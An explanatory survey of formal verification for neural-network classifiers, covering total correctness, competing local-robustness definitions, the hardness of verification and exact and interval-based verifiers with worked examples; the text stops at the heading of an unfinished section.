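# What can be verified about the robustness of statistical classifiers, compared with formal total correctness

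## Total correctness and why classifiers lack the specification it needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves on every input, including untested ones. The classical goal is total correctness, which means that the program always finishes and its output always meets a specification. A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

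A statistical classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes. Its developers fit a function to labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", instead of writing rules by hand, and the fitted function labels new photographs. Such a function can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its label when someone alters the pixels too slightly to notice. Researchers call the altered photographs adversarial examples, and they call a classifier robust when alterations of a given kind don't change its label.

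Several kinds of robustness have exact definitions, and existing programs can prove them. But nobody can prove total correctness for a classifier of photographs. The main obstacle is the lack of a written specification, not a shortage of computing power.

### Preconditions, postconditions and termination

The idea of proving programs correct is almost as old as the computer. In 1949 Alan Turing suggested that programmers annotate a routine with assertions which a checker could then verify one at a time, as Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, recount. The notation that became standard goes back to 1969 and to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. In its modern form it reads

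{P} S {Q}

where S is a program, P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The whole expression means that if P is true before S starts, Q will be true when S finishes.

For a sorting program, P requires that the input be a finite list of numbers. Q requires that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. The requirement to keep the same numbers is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy Q.

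One crude sorting program looks for two neighbouring numbers of which the left is greater than the right, swaps them, and repeats until no such pair remains. When it stops, Q holds. It always stops, because each swap lowers by one the number of pairs, neighbouring or not, that are in the wrong order, and that number cannot fall below zero. (Turing had already proposed proving termination by means of a quantity that keeps decreasing.) If the programmer mistakenly writes "greater than or equal to", the output is still sorted whenever the program stops, but given a list with two equal numbers, the program will swap them back and forth for ever.

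*Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) describes the two cases in terms still used today. The faulty version is partially correct because every result it delivers is right, while the original is totally correct because it also terminates on every permitted input.

Hoare's worked example has the same gap as the faulty sort. It divides x by y through repeated subtraction, starting with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that x = r + y × q and r < y when the program finishes. If y is zero, the loop never ends. The theorem is still true because it covers only runs that finish, and Hoare stated that the axioms gave no basis for proving termination. Requiring y > 0 guarantees that the loop ends, since r then shrinks on every pass.

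### The classifier as a program

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the 784 brightness values, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that make up a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The margin is the score of the intended class minus the highest score of any other class, and the classifier returns the intended class as long as the margin stays positive. If a picture of a cat receives 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "horse", its margin is 0.8.

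Calling an alteration small requires a distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. The most common choice is L∞, the largest change to any single pixel, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Another is L2, the Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The two can give quite different sizes for the same alteration. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on either measure, but brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives 0.01 in L∞ and 0.28 in L2. An input's perturbation set is the set of altered versions over which a guarantee is meant to hold. It is often every input within some distance ε of the original, and ε is then called the radius.

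Most of the classifiers that researchers try to verify are feed-forward neural networks, which pass their input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values by zero. A network with 784 inputs, one layer of 100 units and 10 output scores performs 79,400 multiplications, whatever the picture shows. It has no loop that waits for a condition to come true, so it cannot run forever as the faulty sort can. Hoare did count running out of storage or time as failure to terminate, and a network on a small device may well do either. But the storage and time it needs hardly vary from one picture to the next, so a trial run will usually expose the problem. Termination, which is half of total correctness, therefore takes almost no work to establish, and the other half is to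 show that the output satisfies Q.

### The missing postcondition

A proof needs a postcondition Q that is a formula relating the 784 input numbers to the output, with every term defined. The obvious candidate, "the output is the label that a person would give", is clear enough as an instruction to a colleague, but it depends on human perception, and nobody has reduced how people label pictures to a formula over pixels.

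Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. They ask what the specification would be for the module of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, but they don't offer one. They think a specification for such a component is hard to write, and perhaps impossible where the task amounts to a version of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's.

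A task can be hard to perform but easy to specify. Factoring a large number is laborious, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. The result of sorting is also easy to check. Recognising a cat is different because checking a proposed label takes the same skill as producing it, and that skill is what the specification was supposed to describe.

One could define the right label as whichever label most people on a panel choose. But the panel would have to rule on every possible picture, and a proof could use only the rulings someone had recorded. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. A second, larger network could replace the panel. This would provide a formula, but a proof would show only that two learned functions agree, and both could make the same mistake.

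Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole car and leaving its recogniser without an exact specification. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is a precise requirement that does not mention machine learning. For cars this looks like the right place to start, but the difficulty remains. The car's software detects objects only through its sensors and recogniser, so a proof that the car keeps its distance needs assumptions about how those can err. For the recogniser itself, Seshia and colleagues would accept a "likely specification" inferred from examples of behaviour.

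What machine learning has in place of a specification is the labelled test set. Strictly speaking, a test set of 10,000 pictures *is* a formal specification. Its precondition is that the input be one of the 10,000, and its postcondition that the output equal the label on file. A lookup table satisfies it completely. For any other picture it imposes no requirement whatever, even if that picture differs from a listed one in a single pixel. (A few networks imitate a table or formula that already exists, and for those a full specification is available.)

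Practitioners still rely on test sets because accuracy on a random sample predicts accuracy on further samples from the same source. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) points out two weaknesses in this reasoning. The guarantees of statistical learning theory are often too conservative for engineers to use. They also typically assume that inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker can choose inputs from outside it.

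### Correct code, proved properties and right answers

A claim to have "verified" a classifier can mean three things. It can mean that the code outputs the scores defined by the network's weights and layer formulas. It can mean that the network, as a mathematical function, has some stated property, for example that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel alters its answer on a certain picture. Or it can mean that the predictions are right. The first two can hold without the third. A network that answers "cat" to every picture is as robust as any function can be, and its code may be flawless, but it misclassifies every picture of a dog.

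Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much faster to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude, in collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Such work had historically taken experts years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. The project turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem that, for all inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel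 of the proof assistant Rocq, a small program that accepts only valid steps of logic, checked them.

In Hoare's notation, these theorems have a very weak postcondition. A compression library that silently corrupted every file could satisfy it. The theorems also hold for a model of the machine, in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V processor with Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A similar proof for the software that runs a classifier would be useful because it would show that no picture can crash the program, but it would not show that the program multiplies the weights correctly.

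Richer postconditions can be proved when people know how to write them. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol down to the machine code. They proved properties including forward secrecy, which keeps earlier messages secret even if an attacker later steals the keys. Google DeepMind's AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust without proof. Cryptographers had spent decades working out what "secrecy" should mean before any agent could prove it of a program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells formal verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. The company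 has an interest in that conclusion, but the Signal work supports it. Easier proofs don't help with classifiers when nobody can state the theorem to be proved.

### Proofs, models and the moon

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm.

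Smith argues that designers first model the part of the world that concerns them, and that a model must ignore nearly everything to be useful. They then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that whatever obeys the program will satisfy the specification. The proof relates two descriptions, and if the moon is missing from the model, it will be missing from both. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

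Smith gives the example of a program that must factor a number C into A and B. The specification requires that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and it has a valid proof of correctness. The programmer then amends the specification to exclude 1. The next version may return −1 and −14, which meets the new specification but is still not what anyone wanted.

Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, which is now outdated, since proofs in 2026 cover far larger programs. But Smith treated program size as a separate problem, and the main argument does not depend on it. A better objection is that the argument applies to all of engineering, since every bridge is designed with calculations about a model. Smith would hardly deny this, and grants that attempts at proof are useful and uncover many errors. How much the argument matters depends on how much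 the model differs from what it represents. In sorting there is practically no difference, because the subject matter is itself a list of numbers. For a classifier of photographs, the model is a grid of brightness values, while the subject matter is something like a cat. One can prove a theorem about the grid with complete certainty, but the theorem cannot establish whether numerically close grids look alike to a person.

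### Testing, verification and verifiers

Once a property has been stated, it can be tested or verified. Testing tries particular inputs and looks for failures, while verification argues that the property holds for all the inputs in question. Goodfellow and Papernot express the difference in terms of bounds. If testing finds n inputs on which the system fails, then it fails on at least n, but security requires an assurance that it fails on at most n. They cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", which the early history of adversarial examples illustrates. A classifier might withstand the fast gradient sign method, a quick way of computing a harmful alteration to an input, and then fail against an attack that spends more computation on the search.

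In this field, a verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample, an input that violates the property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed and answer "unknown" in the harder cases. Losing soundness would be more serious, though the programs that claim to be sound also have faults.

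Suppose a classifier labels all 1,000 test pictures correctly, and we want to know for which pictures no alteration within a fixed radius changes the label. An attack finds an alteration that changes the label for 120 of them. A sound but incomplete verifier proves that no such alteration exists for 800 and returns "unknown" for the other 200. Between 120 and 200 pictures are therefore vulnerable, with 80 undecided. The certified accuracy at that radius, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier has proved the property, is 80 percent.

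This property requires a classifier to give the same label to everything sufficiently close to a picture whose label is already known, so no one has to define a cat. Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limitations in it. First, no one can list in advance all the natural pictures around which the label ought to be constant. Second, the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary, and researchers keep them small so that human observers will agree that everything inside belongs to one class. The region in which a person would still see a cat is presumably much larger, and nobody knows how to specify its shape.

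## Local robustness and its competing definitions

A classifier is locally robust at an image if small changes to the image leave its output unchanged, or nearly unchanged. Researchers have defined this precisely in several ways, and a network can satisfy one definition but violate another. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions and traces each to an existing training method.

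### The four formulas

All four definitions share the precondition that the altered input x′ lies within distance ε of the original input x, but they differ in the postcondition. Here f(x) is the list of the network's outputs for x, one per class, y is the recorded label for x, and f_y is the output for class y. Double bars denote distance.

| Definition | Requirement for every x′ within distance ε of x |
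|---|---|
| Classification robustness | argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y |
| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x′) > η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

Classification robustness means that the labelled class has the highest output, and so is the class argmax picks, at every point in the perturbation set. Its only parameters are ε and the choice of distance.

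Strong classification robustness requires the output for the labelled class to exceed a threshold η, for which 0.52 is a common choice. This works as intended only if the outputs are probabilities. Classifiers usually compute probabilities from scores with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The definition exists because training uses derivatives, and argmax has no useful derivative because it jumps from one class to another.

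Standard robustness ignores the label and requires the outputs for the original and altered inputs to be within a distance δ of each other. Lipschitz robustness instead limits that distance to L times the size of the alteration. With L = 10, an alteration of size 0.1 may change the outputs by up to 1, and one of size 0.01 by up to 0.1. Casadio and colleagues consider this the most desirable of the four properties but also the hardest to interpret. It is not obvious what it means for probabilities to change at most ten times as much as pixels, or why the limit should be ten.

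Terminology for these definitions is not settled. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with δ as the formal specification of robustness. *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) uses "standard local robustness" for the requirement that the predicted class stay the same. A reader therefore needs the formula to know what it means to call a network "robust".

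### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because if x′ is within ε of x, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lε.

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. Suppose an output rises by 0.5 when one pixel goes from 0.500 to 0.501 and is flat everywhere else. Starting from 0.500, it satisfies standard robustness with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, but its slope of 500 violates Lipschitz robustness with L = 10. Casadio and colleagues add that some functions satisfy standard robustness but no Lipschitz bound at all. This is true of functions that jump, but it hardly matters for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. However, nobody knows the constant's value after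 ordinary training, and the easy estimates are far too large to be useful.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is greater than 0.5. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the labelled class has more than half, no other class can have a higher probability. With η = 0.4 the implication can fail, because the labelled class could have 0.45 and another class 0.55. Classification robustness does not imply strong classification robustness when η is greater than 0.5, because the labelled class can have the highest probability with only 0.4 if two other classes have 0.3 each.

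If no score can change by more than δ, the class stays the same whenever δ is less than half the margin between the two highest scores. Suppose those scores are 3.0 and 2.0 for a picture. If δ is 0.4, the worst case is 2.6 against 2.4, and the class stays the same. If δ is 0.6, the worst case is 2.4 against 2.6, so the class may change. It need not, since the network might never lower the first score and raise the second by that much at the same time.

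Suppose a classifier has a known Lipschitz constant L, with changes to both inputs and scores measured in the L∞ norm. Each score then moves by at most L times the size of the input change. If the margin is the gap between the two highest scores, the predicted class cannot change within a radius smaller than the margin divided by 2L. For scores of 3.0 and 2.0 and L = 10, that is 0.05. The margin alone gives no such guarantee. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) contains a proof that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at a point and still be arbitrarily unstable around it.

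Unless something is known about the margin, the two class-based definitions neither imply nor follow from either of the other two. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a handwritten digit as a 7 with 51 percent probability. If a small alteration lowers this to 49 percent and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails although the output has barely changed. It holds if the alteration raises the probability to 91 percent, even though the output has changed greatly. They consider the class-based verdict wrong in both cases and advise avoiding class-based definitions where possible. This advice goes too far for systems that act on the label alone, such as a car that brakes for one label but not another, because the drop from 51 to 49 percent would change the car's behavior.

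Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that classification robustness can be impossible to satisfy if the data contain borderline cases. Suppose two pictures with different labels differ by at most 0.15 in any pixel, and ε is 0.1. The picture halfway between them is within 0.075 of both, so a robust classifier would have to give it both labels.

Definitions can also take into account the network's confidence, measured as its softmax probability. Afzal and colleagues define a relaxed robustness that allows the class to change if the network's confidence in the new class is below a threshold. In one of their examples, changing pixels by at most 16/255 changes the output from "horse" with 86 percent confidence to "deer" with 24 percent, which the definition allows if the threshold is 80 percent. They also define a stricter property that forbids a steep fall in confidence even if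 the class stays the same, such as a fall from 96 to 22 percent for an image classified as "ship".

Such properties are harder to check because softmax contains exponentials and verifiers work best with linear conditions. Afzal and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with a condition on the gap between the two highest scores. A gap below ln 4, about 1.39, guarantees a confidence below 80 percent, so the substitution is sound. It is also imprecise, because with ten classes a counterexample with a gap above ln 4 may have a confidence of only 31 percent.

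The differences between the definitions matter less for automated checking. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) considers networks whose units replace negative values with zero, with L∞ as the distance. He proves that a question about standard robustness can be converted in linear time into one about classification robustness of a modified network, and vice versa. A good checker for one can therefore be used for the other.

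### An experiment with small networks

In 2021 Casadio and colleagues measured how often small networks satisfied these definitions. They used two sets of greyscale images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and German traffic signs, each with ten classes. Their networks had one layer of 30 units and an output layer of 10. Their verifier, Marabou, could not handle softmax, so they left the outputs as scores and clipped them to between −100 and 100.

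One network for each collection received ordinary training. For each of the others, training also penalised violations of one definition, using an attack to search for them around each training picture. Marabou then tried to prove three of the definitions for 200 test pictures, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and L∞ as the distance. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each definition held.

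| Training | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Clothing: Lipschitz | Signs: classification | Signs: standard | Signs: Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

Low accuracy does not explain the small numbers. Versions of the same networks with 100 units instead of 30 classified 86.6 to 88.2 percent of the clothing and 91.9 to 93.3 percent of the signs correctly.

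Lipschitz training produced the most standard robustness, which fits Casadio and colleagues' advice to train for a stronger property than the one to be proved, but the parameters were not matched. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz definition limits the change in the outputs to 1, while the standard definition allowed a change of δ = 10. The Lipschitz penalty was therefore at least ten times as strict, and a standard penalty with δ = 1 might have done as well. The δ of 10 also explains how the clothing network with Lipschitz training could satisfy standard robustness on every picture but classification robustness on only 34 percent. If each score can change by 10, the class is certain to stay the same only when the top score leads the others by more than 20.

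The column of zeros is harder to interpret because some of the zeros could reflect the limits of the tool. Casadio and colleagues state that no network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any picture, but they also call the property "not yet feasible" for verifiers such as Marabou. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), for example, the formula for Marabou could not include the distance between the inputs, so the researchers checked a fixed bound on output change instead. Training with a penalty doesn't guarantee the property because, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) acknowledges, it only discourages violations between a training example and a sampled neighbour.

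The zeros are now mainly of historical interest. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives a method for computing proven upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of trained networks. Other researchers fix the constant in advance by building every layer, and therefore the whole network, so that it cannot increase distances. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this design to networks with billions of parameters.

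### Stable predictions and correct predictions

Classification robustness as defined above refers to the recorded label. Many papers instead compare the network's prediction with its prediction for the original image, requiring that argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x). Wurm distinguishes the condition that the network assigns a given class to every input in the perturbation set from the condition that it assigns the same class, whichever that is, to all of them. The two conditions are equivalent if the network classifies the original image correctly.

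If a definition of robustness requires only that the predicted class stay the same, a network can be robust and wrong. Suppose a photograph of a dog receives 3.0 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", and no permitted alteration changes a score by more than 0.4. A verifier can then prove that the prediction stays "cat". If the definition requires the true label instead, the network fails on the unaltered photograph, which is itself part of the perturbation set. In the words of Brau and colleagues, a certificate for a "confidently wrong" prediction guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong for nearby inputs.

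Casadio and colleagues prefer to define robustness in training relative to the network's own output. A robustness penalty based on the true label also penalizes stable mistakes, which are wrong predictions that small input changes don't alter. It therefore partly duplicates the ordinary training objective, and the weights given to accuracy and robustness no longer separate the two. But users have little interest in stable mistakes, so Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, require the true class's score to stay above all the others.

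Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the classifier gets right and the verifier proves stable. If a verifier proves stability for 750 of 1,000 test pictures and the classifier gets 30 of those 750 wrong, the certified accuracy is 72 percent, even though 75 percent of the pictures are proven stable.

Even the "true" label of an altered image x′ is an assumption, because only the original image x was labelled. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows an altered handwritten 0 that the network classifies as a 6 and that also resembles a 6.

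### Proofs, attacks and random samples

Networks seldom satisfy any of these definitions on every picture, so researchers measure how close they come. Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measures. Constraint satisfaction is the share of pictures for which the requirement holds throughout the perturbation set, and establishing it takes a proof. Constraint security is the share for which an attack finds no violation. To measure constraint accuracy, they draw random points from each perturbation set and count how many meet the requirement.

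The attack was projected gradient descent, which calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this without leaving the perturbation set. The share of pictures that a sound verifier proves robust is a lower bound on the true share, and the share that withstands the attack is an upper bound, so *LiST* (2026) treats the two figures as complementary.

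Random sampling is a much easier test to pass. Casadio and colleagues used it and obtained 100 percent for standard robustness and over 98 percent for strong classification robustness, but they considered such results deceptive.

Sampling misses so much because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can make them add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight equal to w or −w. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε can make every change push the score in the same direction, for a total of 784εw. If the changes are random and uniform between −ε and ε, the typical total (the standard deviation) is εw × √(784/3), or about 16εw. The attack moves the score about 48 times as far. Real networks are not linear, but they have the same imbalance between coordinated and random changes.

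A good result from sampling is therefore weak evidence about the worst case and cannot replace an attack. An attack doesn't replace sampling either, because a random point occasionally violates a requirement where the attack found nothing. Sampling is the right tool for estimating how often a user will meet a violation when nobody is trying to cause one, but the estimate depends on how the samples are distributed. Casadio and colleagues sampled uniformly from the perturbation set, and the noise in a real camera may be distributed quite differently.

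## How a verifier decides whether an input is locally robust

A verifier can decide whether a classifier is locally robust at a correctly labelled picture by finding the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. If that margin is positive, the classifier is robust there. Otherwise, the point where it occurs is a counterexample. With ten classes, the verifier usually has nine of these minimisation problems to solve, one for each rival class, and all nine minima must be positive.

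A verifier often does not need the exact minimum margin. A proof that the margin never falls below 0.1 establishes robustness even if the true minimum is 0.4, and a single altered picture with a negative margin shows that the input is not robust. Verifiers therefore put most of their effort into lower bounds on the minimum, while attacks such as projected gradient descent supply upper bounds. An input is hard to decide when the best lower bound is negative but no attack succeeds.

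### A network with one input

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the methods differ. It has one input x, two classes and two hidden units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 0.5). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for the function that replaces negative values with zero. The intended class scores 1 + a and the other class scores b, so

margin = 1 + a − b = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

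The original input is 0 and the radius is 1, which lets x lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

Each unit is off when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and outputs its input unchanged. Two units have four possible on/off patterns, and within each pattern the margin changes linearly with the classifier's input.

| Unit a | Unit b | Values of x | Margin | Smallest margin |
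|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 |
| on | on | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | off | none | – | – |

The smallest margin is 0.5, so the classifier is robust.

This approach works for any ReLU network if the perturbation set is a box, as it is for the L∞ distance. For a given pattern, every score is a linear function of the input, and the inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Minimising a linear function under linear inequalities is called linear programming, and it takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a network without ReLU units needs just one such calculation. But each ReLU unit can double the number of patterns, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about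 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, which is a reason to doubt that any method can avoid searching through the patterns. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a quick method for finding solutions would also give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the *Reluplex* proof and repaired them.

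Proving that the problem is NP-complete requires showing, among other things, that a counterexample can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the altered input and running the network on it, but they did not show that, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on and which are off, using one bit per unit. Linear programming then either finds an input that fits this pattern and violates the property or shows that no such input exists. A standard theorem about linear programs also limits the number of digits a counterexample needs.

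The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as a known NP-complete one. The usual choice is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula such as

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

The idea is to build a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. Sälzer and Lange manage this with a single layer of ReLU units, and their construction translates directly into a question about local robustness. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Its margin is

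margin = Σᵢ (½ − |xᵢ − ½|) + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ),

where tⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j, counting xᵢ for "Xᵢ" and 1 − xᵢ for "not Xᵢ". (Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).) Neither sum can be negative. The sum over i is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the sum over j is then zero only if every clause contains at least one true term.

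For the formula above, setting all four variables to false violates only the first clause, and the margin is 1. Changing X₂ and X₄ to true satisfies all three clauses and reduces the margin to 0. The permitted inputs are those within ½ of the point where every coordinate equals ½. The network is therefore locally robust at that point if and only if the formula has no solution, so a fast verifier for all networks could also solve 3SAT quickly.

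The original proof failed to force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added units for this purpose, but Sälzer and Lange showed that those units also accept every value in between.

A counterexample is a short proof that a network is not robust. Deciding whether no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig explains, and nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every robust network. A verifier may have to account for an enormous number of cases to show that a network is robust.

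This hardness result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles rather than trained networks. But simplifying the network does not easily remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange show that searching for an input that meets given conditions on inputs and outputs stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Limiting the number of ReLU units to a fixed maximum makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but this is little help for a network of 100,000 units.

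### Exact encodings

To use an exact encoding, a verifier describes the whole network as a set of constraints, adds the condition that the margin is zero or less, and runs a solver to check whether any values satisfy them all. Bollig writes a ReLU unit with input z and output y as "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". SMT solvers, which are general-purpose solvers for logic and arithmetic, can process this directly, but they try both cases of each "or". Katz and colleagues found this practical only for very small networks.

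Their own program, Reluplex, postpones the choice between cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities that starts from trial values and adjusts them until every constraint holds. Reluplex stores a unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the unit would compute from that input.

In outline, a search on the small network could go as follows. The program wants 1 + a − b ≤ 0 and starts with x, a and b all at 0. It raises b to 1 to satisfy the inequality. For b to be 1, x must be 0.5, so a must be 0.5 too, and the margin is back at 0.5. Raising b to 1.5 moves x to 1 and a to 1, and again the margin is 0.5. Since every repair causes a new violation, the program eventually splits the problem on unit a:

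- If a is on, x is at least 0, so b is also on and the margin is exactly 0.5.
- If a is off, x is at most 0, so b is at most 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.5.

Both cases contradict the inequality. No counterexample exists, and the network is robust.

The implementation split on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also kept narrowing the possible range of each variable, because a unit needs no split if its input must be positive or must be negative. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units settled all the others.

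"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, the commercial solver Gurobi answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Robustness queries became much slower as the radius grew. A larger perturbation set generally leaves more units that could be either on or off. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 but 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

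Mixed-integer programming is the other main exact approach, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied it to this problem. It extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. In the encoding that Sälzer and Lange describe, a unit with input p and output y has a switch z, which is 0 for on and 1 for off, and an auxiliary variable s:

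p = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z.

If z is 0, s must be 0 and y equals p. If z is 1, y must be 0 and p cannot be positive. The constants must be large enough that p always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺.

Constants that are too large slow the search but do not make the answer wrong. A solver usually starts by allowing fractional values for the switches, which gives an ordinary linear program and a lower bound on the margin. For unit b in the small network, the tightest constants are M⁻ = 0.5 and M⁺ = 1.5. With these, the bound is 0.25, which already proves robustness. Setting both constants to 10 lowers the bound to −4.25, so the solver has to try switch settings to reach the same conclusion.

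Both exact methods are sound and complete, apart from rounding errors, but both can run out of time on large networks. Their completeness also depends on the network's units being piecewise linear. Bollig considers a specification language for networks that may use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, as well as ReLU. Deciding its formulas is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, and it is not known whether any algorithm can solve that problem.

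### Interval propagation

A verifier can quickly calculate a lower bound rather than search exactly, but the bound may be too low. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes such methods as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one.

The simplest way to represent such a set is with an interval for each number in the network. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. If u lies between 0 and 1 and v between 1 and 2, then 2u − 3v lies between −6 and −1. For a ReLU unit, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval.

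In the small network, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 1.5. The margin 1 + a − b therefore lies between −0.5 and 2, which is inconclusive. A margin of −0.5 would require both a = 0 and b = 1.5, but a is 0 only if x is at most 0, and b is 1.5 only if x is 1. Separate intervals for a and b omit the fact that both depend on x.

Interval propagation is sound, because the true value always lies inside the interval, and it takes little more computation than running the network twice. It is not complete, because it loses information at every layer. In a deep network, the intervals usually become too wide to prove anything unless the network was trained for this method.

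### Linear bounds and their slopes

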